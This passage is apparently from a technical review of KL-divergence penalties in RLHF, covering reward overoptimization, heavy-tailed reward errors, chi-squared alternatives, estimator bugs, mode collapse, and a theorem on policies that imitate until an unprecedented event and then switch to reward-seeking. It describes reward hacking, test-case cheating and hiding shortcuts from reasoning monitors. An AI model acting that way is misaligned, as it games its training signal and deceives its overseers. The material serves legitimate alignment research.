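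The policy doesn't affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

If one response's reward is Δ higher than another's, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(Δ/β). At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 148.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The penalty keeps the optimal policy spread over a range of responses, whereas without it the policy would give only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward were perfect. But errors in the reward also count as evidence. If the reward is the true value V plus an error X, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(V/β) and by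 exp(X/β), so an overrated response gains as much as one that deserves the same score.

### What the penalty charges for

The KL divergence equals the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's responses, minus the policy's entropy, which measures how varied those responses are. The first term is larger when the reference model is less likely to give those responses. Neither term measures harm, so if the reference model is equally likely to give a careful answer and a dangerous one, the penalty for moving toward either is the same.

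The KL penalty is also limited in size. A policy that always gives one response y has a KL divergence of log(1/π_ref(y)) from the reference model. If the reference model gives that response once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8 nats (using natural logarithms). At β = 0.1, the penalty is then 1.4 units of reward, so an error that adds more than that to the response's reward outweighs the penalty for giving it every time.

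Exact texts are usually much rarer than that. For a response with a log-probability of −247, like those in the earlier DPO example, the penalty would be 24.7 units at the same β. The penalty therefore strongly discourages one bizarre string, but only weakly discourages a kind of response that the reference model already gives occasionally. If the reference model flatters the user in one response in a thousand, a policy that always flatters has a divergence of only 6.9 nats, provided it keeps the same mix of flattering responses. An extra 0.69 units of reward for flattery would offset that penalty.

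### A rare output with a huge reward

Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one kind of output a reward of a million and everything else 0, and the reference model produces that output once in a million times. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand costs

0.001·log(1,000) + 0.999·log(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006 nats.

Expected reward rises from 1 to 1,000, while 99.9% of outputs stay the same. A developer who tracked only average reward and KL divergence would think the model had improved enormously while barely changing.

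At any ordinary β, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective produces the mistaken output almost every time, with the full divergence of 13.8 nats. The nearly unchanged policy is not that optimum, but it is more relevant when developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. A cap of 0.01 nats would still allow this policy.

### Heavy and light tails

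*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether such policies exist depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of a reward above x falls as x grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws have heavy tails, and the normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

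By their Theorem 1, if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves any chosen average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof moves a probability of c/t onto outputs with rewards above t, which adds at least about c to the average reward, however large t is. The table shows the divergence for c = 10 when the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³, a power law, and when it is e^(−x).

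| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | KL, power law | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every power-law case and by 10 in every exponential case. With the power law, the policy achieves this gain with almost no KL divergence from the reference model by relying on rarer, more extreme outputs. With the exponential tail, extreme outputs are so rare under the reference model that relying on them never reduces the divergence.

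Theorem 2 shows that this cannot happen when the reward has light tails. A limit on the divergence then limits the average reward, and the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does. For normally distributed rewards, a divergence of K nats can raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result from distributions of rewards to language models, because suitable probabilities for each token can produce any distribution over finished texts.

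Together, these theorems describe what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If true value is light-tailed but errors make the reward heavy-tailed, the measured reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero, leaving true value no higher than before training. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieved nothing, not that it caused a disaster.

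Theorem 4 gives the conditions under which the penalty works. If true value V and error X are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence matters because the factors exp(V/β) and exp(X/β) then act separately, so exp(X/β) doesn't change the distribution of V. Some of the divergence still goes into raising the error instead of true value. If V and X are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 10 nats raises true value by 3.2, compared with 4.5 for a reward without error.

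Light-tailed errors are not enough unless they are also independent of true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a true value between −1 and 1 get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get none. The error averages zero at every true value, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors. As selection on the score gets stricter, the average true value approaches 1 and goes no higher.

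### How real reward models score extreme text

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed too.

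Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs with a method developed for attacking chatbots. The highest-scoring one was only about 2 units above Llama's average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain under 0.03 in average reward. For these models, a KL penalty would easily have deterred that exploit.

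The evidence is reassuring, but only about one danger in two small models. A stronger search might have found a better exploit, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, but it can introduce its own error. Clipping a trading system's rewards, for example, would give large and ruinous losses the same reward.

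### True reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide a "gold" reward in place of the true one. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preference labels, then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models.

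The gold reward first rose and then fell, even as the score from the smaller model kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the curve

gold reward = d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL,

fitted well, with constants a and b that depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the reward model picks one, the last term was b·d instead of b·log d. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline, while a larger policy exploited the reward model about as much as a smaller one.

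Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much like stopping training early, but didn't measurably improve the gold reward at any given divergence. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings, and they left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning runs. In this setup, the penalty could keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward, but only at the right strength.

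The decline seems to conflict with the theorems about light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true value are not independent, so responses with very high errors also tend to have features people dislike.

Later experiments found similar curves for methods such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to results from these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

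Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and the gain from training on M comparisons with a divergence of at most K is no more than

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence can't raise this limit and only gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Data also helps very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful divergence from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the largest possible gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

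Experiments tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Across the range of data tested, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and didn't train a policy, which can move further from its starting point.

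### Charging more for rare outputs

The KL penalty is weak against exploits that are rare under the reference model because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio over the policy's outputs minus 1, grows with the ratio itself, so it penalizes these exploits more heavily.

| New frequency of the output | KL | Chi-squared |
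|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

A chi-squared penalty also works for many heavy-tailed reward distributions. The gain in average reward over the reference policy is at most the standard deviation of reward under the reference policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A policy therefore can't get unlimited average reward with almost no penalty unless that standard deviation is infinite, as it is for the heaviest power-law tails.

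*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) introduces χPO, a variant of DPO that penalizes both KL and χ² divergence from the reference model. It replaces the log of the probability ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its log. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under KL alone can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R/β). The combined penalty lowers that limit to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to 11.

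One example shows why this helps. Half of the time, a reference model gives a safe, average response with a true reward of 0.5. Two other responses are rare, each with a probability of 0.5% when the dataset has 100 comparisons. One has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, but quite possibly neither appears in the data, so the learner may confuse them. The remaining responses have a reward of 0. Suppose the learner gets the two rare responses the wrong way round, and β is 0.1.

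| Policy | Probability of the bad rare response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| Optimal under KL | 60% | 0.20 |
| Optimal under the combined penalty | 3% | 0.47 |

Comparing the penalties at a single β is a little unfair because the combined penalty is stronger. But even with the best β for each, the KL policy reaches only about 0.42 and the combined-penalty policy 0.48. Huang and colleagues prove that the difference matters more as the dataset grows, because the KL policy approaches 0.5 far more slowly.

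### Penalizing where actions lead

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached the same divergence by a different route. They assume that the reward used in training has a correlation ρ with the true reward on the reference model's behavior. If training raises the measured reward by G standard deviations, then true reward rises by at least

(1/ρ)·[G − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

standard deviations. With ρ = 0.8 and G = 1, a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees an improvement of 0.5. At a divergence of 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so true reward may have fallen.

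This guarantee requires a divergence that compares occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual KL penalty compares only the choices made in each situation, and small changes in those choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the original, but its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

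Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with each penalty and reported the median true reward at the best penalty strength. For the chatbot, they used the scores of a larger reward model as the true reward.

| Training | Chatbot | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on choices | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on choices | 16.94 | −74.8 |
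| KL on occupancy | as for choices | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | as for choices | −47.6 |

The chatbot results are good evidence that a well-tuned KL penalty can prevent a collapse. They give little reason to replace it with chi-squared, whose advantage is smaller than the variation between repeated KL runs. In glucose control, whether the penalty covered occupancy mattered much more than which divergence it used. That is a reason for caution about the standard penalty when language models act over many steps, though none of these experiments tested such agents.

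Another approach penalizes a change inside the network. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines energy loss as the sum of absolute values entering a layer minus the sum leaving it. Energy loss in the final layer rose during reinforcement learning, most of all for responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model. The paper's method, EPPO, subtracts from the reward any change in energy loss relative to the model before reinforcement learning.

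With Llama-3-8B on prompts from a helpfulness dataset and GPT-4 as the judge, EPPO won 59% of comparisons against training with a KL penalty and lost 11%. Against training with no penalty, it won 76% and lost 7%, which suggests that the KL penalty had already removed part of the problem. But energy loss is a symptom of exploitation, and a model trained to suppress it might find exploits that don't produce it. This risk is worth taking seriously because, in the small training run in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, the model left a larger share of its shortcuts unmentioned when training put pressure on its written reasoning.

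### The penalty in the code

Training code can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the KL divergence from samples. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that an accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. A change in the policy affects both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response. If the code simply differentiates the estimate for a sampled response, it misses the second effect.

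In this example, the reference model gives two possible responses a probability of 50% each, while the policy gives the first 90% and the second 10%. The gradient below is the average rate at which each loss rises with the probability of the first response. In the formulas, w is π(y)/π_ref(y).

| Quantity that the code differentiates | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 2.20 |
| log w | 0 |
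| log w + 1/w − 1 | 4.44 |
| ½(log w)² | 2.20 |

The plain log-ratio estimates the divergence correctly on average, but differentiating it has no average effect on the policy, so the penalty adds only noise. The estimate in the third row is popular and has less random variation, but its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The squared version of the log-ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence but gives the correct gradient. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward and treating the result as an ordinary reward also gives the correct gradient.

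The reversed divergence mainly penalizes a policy for no longer giving the reference model's usual responses. It depends very little on how rarely the reference model gave an output that the policy now favors, so it is a poor defense against exploits. Suppose one output has a mistaken reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, the reference model gives that output once in a million times, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy gives that output 2% of the time under the intended penalty and 90% of the time under the reversed one.

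Tang and Munos found these problems in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for reasoning models. Many implementations also sum a separate penalty for each token, ignoring how earlier tokens affect the divergence at later ones. In small simulated problems, the popular estimate led to the optimum of the reversed objective. In language models, Tang and Munos report that the correct gradient makes a significant difference when the divergence is large. When a KL penalty fails, the cause may therefore be its implementation rather than the penalty itself.

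### Training without the penalty

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Some recipes for reasoning models then drop the KL penalty. DAPO (2025) omits it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Dr. GRPO (2025) omits it because a rule-based check, unlike a learned reward model, doesn't become unreliable when the policy's responses change. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. DAPO's gains came from several changes together, so they don't show how much dropping the penalty contributed.

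Wang, Shen and colleagues studied the penalty in a simpler setting in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), where a one-layer model learned to find paths through a network of 100 points. They proved that, without the penalty, the probability of a wrong path between the pairs of points used in training goes to zero. Adding the penalty preserved more variety in the paths but sometimes lowered accuracy. The check in this experiment was perfect, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty stops a model from exploiting errors in its reward.

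Real checks have loopholes, so a program may pass every test by recognizing the test cases instead of solving the problem. A reward of 0 or 1 at least prevents a rare exploit from raising the average reward much, because using it 0.1% of the time adds at most 0.001.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's relative odds between any two responses with the same reward. Without the penalty, every mixture of honest solutions and successful cheats earns the same reward, and the outcome depends on which ones training happens to reinforce. If the reference model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and cheats successfully 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy with a very small β cheats in about 1% of its responses. On a harder problem, where the reference model succeeds honestly only 0.01% of the time and still cheats 0.1% of the time, that figure rises to about 91%.

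## Does staying close to the reference model keep behavior human-like?

A KL penalty usually keeps a model's sentences fluent and slows its drift away from ordinary language. It doesn't guarantee that the model will act as a person would, because the reference model only imitates people, and a policy can exploit the cases where it does so inaccurately.

### The reference model is not a person

The intuition behind the penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that the reference model has a style worth keeping. If the goal is good behavior, this reasoning assumes that a policy close to the reference model also behaves like the people that model imitates, and that behaving like people is acceptable. The first assumption is doubtful because, as the textbook notes, the reference is most often an instruction-tuned model, which developers have already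 trained to follow requests. The second assumption fails whenever people lie or make mistakes.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the first assumption can fail even when the reference model is a pure imitator. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and the reference model takes it 1% of the time. The person's KL divergence from the reference model is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the reference model exactly has a divergence of 0 from it, but an infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does something the person never does. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which ensures that two points close to a third are fairly close to each other.

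The infinite divergence overstates the difference in behavior, since the policy and the person still act alike 99% of the time. The danger is that reinforcement learning can amplify the remaining 1%. Raising it to 50% puts the policy 1.6 nats from the reference model, and raising it to 100% puts it 4.6 nats away. Training a model to imitate people does little to remove such differences, because it minimizes the person's divergence from the model. That divergence rises steeply when the model gives too little probability to something people do, but barely changes when it gives a little probability to something they never do.

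### How an exploit becomes cheap

Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 explains why even an excellent imitator leaves openings of this kind. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the human actions it has seen, gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and then adjusts the weights according to how well the programs predict.

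For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer program can make the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then switch to pursuing the reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Human data can't change that ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until the event occurs.

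When it does occur, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that now pursue the reward. A policy that makes the same switch therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or 0.69·Δ nats, however long it continues. The published statement divides Δ by log 2, which gives a looser bound. The divergence stays bounded because the imitator also learns from the policy's actions. After a few reward-seeking actions, it assigns a higher probability to further ones.

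The extra instructions must detect the event, compute the reward and specify how high a reward to aim for. They don't have to describe the exploit, because the program can search for it. If they take 100 bits, the switch adds at most 69 nats of KL divergence. With β at 0.1, the penalty is at most 6.9 units of reward. An exploit that gains an extra 0.01 per step would offset that in about 700 steps.

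The policy can imitate the reference model without penalty until the event occurs, so it only needs to wait. More human data would help if it used up the simple events that could serve as a trigger, leaving only complex ones. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses time steps as events. "Step one billion", for example, has a short description, and it has never happened before when it arrives.

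### What the theorem does and doesn't imply

No real machine can carry out Solomonoff induction, and no language model keeps a weight for every possible program, so the theorem doesn't establish a safe KL limit for any particular model. It proves that a policy with low KL divergence from the reference model and nearly the highest possible reward exists, but not that training will find it. A limit tighter than the bound might still work. The theorem also implies danger only where such a high reward is itself a bad sign, as when an agent can earn it only by taking control of its own reward.

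The result weakens the hope that better imitation alone will make the penalty reliable, since even an ideal imitator has the problem. It doesn't depend on heavy-tailed reward errors, because the theorem's rewards lie between 0 and 1. A real network might rule out strange behavior more firmly than an ideal reasoner would, and Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment to test this.

### A teacher that says nothing

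The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. In a written conversation, Mixtral played a student, and an agent that adjusted Mixtral's next-token probabilities played the teacher. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a workable strength. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning at all. They instead built the agent so that its expected divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

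The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and a silent conversation could fit many turns because empty turns use few tokens. With a 20-nat budget, the agent could keep the conversation silent, and it also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With a 10-nat budget, it couldn't ensure empty replies, but it used almost the whole budget to move the conversation toward silence.

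GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents over the 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points, but they probably reflect only the number of transcripts compared. The results come from three training runs at each budget. Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run because that agent received much less reward than the others. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of well-optimized policies, but it leaves out a case in which training failed to find a strategy with as much reward. The smaller budget did limit the damage, and they didn't report results for budgets below 10 nats.

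A budget of 10 nats lets the policy always do something the reference model does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of people than from Mixtral's, but they guessed the human frequency rather than measuring it.

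The experiment shows that a real language model can assign a simple, unhumanlike pattern enough probability for reinforcement learning to exploit it without moving the policy far from that model. It doesn't confirm the theorem itself, because the agents didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and silence is a simple behavior whether or not it earns the most reward.

### Total divergence matters more than the average per token

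The agents used much of their KL budget in the first few turns. After several silent exchanges, Mixtral itself predicts more silence, so staying silent adds little KL divergence. A 20-nat budget averages only 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens, which makes the change in behavior look minor.

To test whether that average is informative, Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence per token, but the teacher did not behave more normally. The share of empty responses stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, since more of each conversation came after the switch. They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence.

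Training for mathematical reasoning also concentrates its effects in a few tokens. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. With one training recipe, the two made nearly identical predictions at over 98% of token positions. Yet when the original model wrote the answers and the team substituted the trained model's choices for an average of 38 tokens per answer, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 8% to over 25%. Replacing about 29 tokens in the trained model's answers with the original's choices erased the gain. This change was an improvement, but a harmful change could be just as concentrated.

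In the LessWrong forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one participant argued that the KL penalty keeps sentences natural but doesn't restrain long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead step by step to reward hacking. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, another reader suggested also checking whether a high-level summary of the output looks normal, but had not tested the idea.

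### Why total variation distance does worse

Total variation distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one policy into another, and unlike KL divergence, it obeys the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy optimized under a limit on this distance raises the probability only of actions that earn the highest possible reward. If those actions are harmful, the limit does not prevent the harm, even when the reference policy perfectly copies a trusted person.

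Suppose people give response A 60% of the time, B 39.9% and C 0.1%. The rewards are 0 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C, which exploits an error.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| Best under a total variation limit of 0.1 | 50% | 39.9% | 10.1% |
| Best under a KL penalty that also lowers A to 50% | 50% | 49.9% | 0.13% |

The total variation limit treats all shifts of the same size alike, so the policy moves all the probability it can to C. The KL penalty heavily penalizes a hundredfold increase in C's probability, so most of the shifted probability goes to B instead. If people never gave response C, any finite KL limit would exclude it, while the total variation limit would still allow the policy to give it 10% of the time.

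### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the reference model. They use an imitator from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

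| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Plausible model 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | – |
| Imitator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the imitator's set of plausible models includes a correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person, and the policy can't take an action that the person never takes. The set includes the correct model with high probability if that model was among the imitator's initial candidates and the threshold for plausibility is low enough.

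The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated an imitator that chose restaurants for a travel agency's demanding clients, using about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times, or on roughly 4% of client requests. No client quit in 20 runs.

Nobody has an efficient way to do this for a language model. An ensemble of separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because it might omit an important possibility. Frequent requests for help would also be a problem in long texts. If the models' disagreement left 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator would have about an 87% chance of asking for help at least once during a 200-token answer.

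*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) introduces a related but more practical method. Consensus sampling draws an output from one of several models and is more likely to accept it if the other models also give it a high probability. The acceptance probability is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give the output, divided by the average of all of them. With three models and s = 2, an output with probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.001 has a 3% chance of acceptance. After R failed attempts, the method returns no answer. Its risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which ones those are. But Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may have very few likely outputs in common, in which case the method would seldom return an answer.

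### Do trained models keep human style and human errors?

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (October 2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald tested whether a KL penalty preserves English speakers' habit of sometimes leaving out an optional "that", depending on the context. They trained a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into English sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a KL penalty, any length penalty made the model omit "that" over 98% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, the model shifted more gradually, but it still favored the shorter form more as the length penalty grew.

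The KL penalty also seemed to limit how far the habit spread. The model began to omit "that" in similar constructions absent from its training. The preference for brevity extended to unrelated constructions only without the KL penalty, and then to just one of the four tested. This is good evidence that the penalty offers partial protection, although it covers a few grammatical choices in one small model.

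Studies of training stability also found that a KL penalty gives partial protection against collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own confidence and found that the penalty delayed their collapse but did not prevent it. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this.

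The penalty can also make text less expressive. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that raising the KL coefficient made the emotional tone of summaries less varied, while their overlap with reference texts rose slightly. Whether the summaries became less human-like depends on how much emotion people would have put into them.

Human-like behavior includes human mistakes, and post-training tends to make models worse at predicting them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version did. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But it grew across generations of Qwen,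 from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

The results from Binz and colleagues show a problem with the choice of reference model, but not how well the KL penalty works, because they didn't vary it. If the reference is an instruction-tuned model, even a perfectly effective penalty would not restore any human-likeness that model had already lost. The loss isn't inevitable, since a model fine-tuned on human responses from such experiments predicted people's behavior better on tasks it had not seen.

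The strongest evidence in the penalty's favor comes from simulated driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by having copies of the same policy share the road. They rewarded the policies only for reaching a destination without crashing or leaving the road. For some policies, they added a KL penalty for diverging from a model trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. In tests among replayed human drivers, the penalty reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7% of scenarios and raised a realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, but off-road driving rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

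This penalty used the reversed divergence, which suits the goal of human-like driving because it mainly discourages a policy from dropping the imitator's habits. The comparison also shows that the most human-like driver may not be the safest. A model trained by imitation on 52 days of driving scored higher for realism, at 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios.

### When imitation holds a model back

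In the LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it required steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit what a more intelligent system achieves.

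The driving policies substantially outperformed the imitators that guided them, so a penalty toward human behavior doesn't cap performance at the imitator's level. The penalty made them slower, averaging 64 steps per trip instead of 38. Cornelisse and colleagues count this as an improvement, because the faster policies cut in and squeezed through narrow gaps.

A penalty can hold a policy back for a worse reason if the imitator is confident where it has no data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policies imitated experts. Each policy chose actions from a bell curve, for which the KL divergence includes the term

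(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²),

where μ and μ₀ are the average actions of the policy and the imitator, and σ₀ is the imitator's spread. In situations the experts never encountered, the imitator's spread shrank toward zero when it should have grown. If the averages differ by 0.5, the term is 0.5 when σ₀ is 0.5 but 50 when σ₀ is 0.05. The penalty therefore pulled hardest toward the imitator where its actions were poor guesses, and learning became slow and unstable. A different kind of imitator, whose uncertainty grew away from the demonstrations, fixed the problem and produced much better policies.

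Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator gives some probability to many behaviors in new situations, which lets a policy exploit unlikely ones. Rudner and colleagues' imitators were too certain in new situations, which blocked improvements. Adjusting only the strength of the penalty can't solve both problems, because a stronger penalty blocks more improvements and a weaker one allows more exploitation.

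*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once training is near the optimum, making the reference model's bad outputs rarer loses some of the penalized reward, because the penalty applies to improvements as well as exploits. The loss is often small. If the reference model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, eliminating that answer while leaving the others in proportion adds only 0.05 nats of divergence from the reference model.

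## Why can a model trained with a KL penalty become less varied?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its reference model, but a policy can lose much variety without moving far. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one method 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A policy that always uses the first method, and otherwise writes as the reference model does, has a divergence of only 0.51 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty for abandoning the second method is 0.005 units of reward.

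Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. The model concentrates on one or a few outputs even though others are just as good. The optimum of the training objective may itself be concentrated on those few outputs. If it isn't, the model can still collapse because the network can't represent the optimum or because training never reaches it.

### Proofs for and against collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to every output the reference model could produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this optimal policy often concentrates most of its probability on a narrow set of outputs, so a model can become less varied even when training works perfectly.

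The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), which is never zero, so every output the reference model can produce remains possible. But some outputs can become so unlikely that users never see them, which makes the model less varied in practice.

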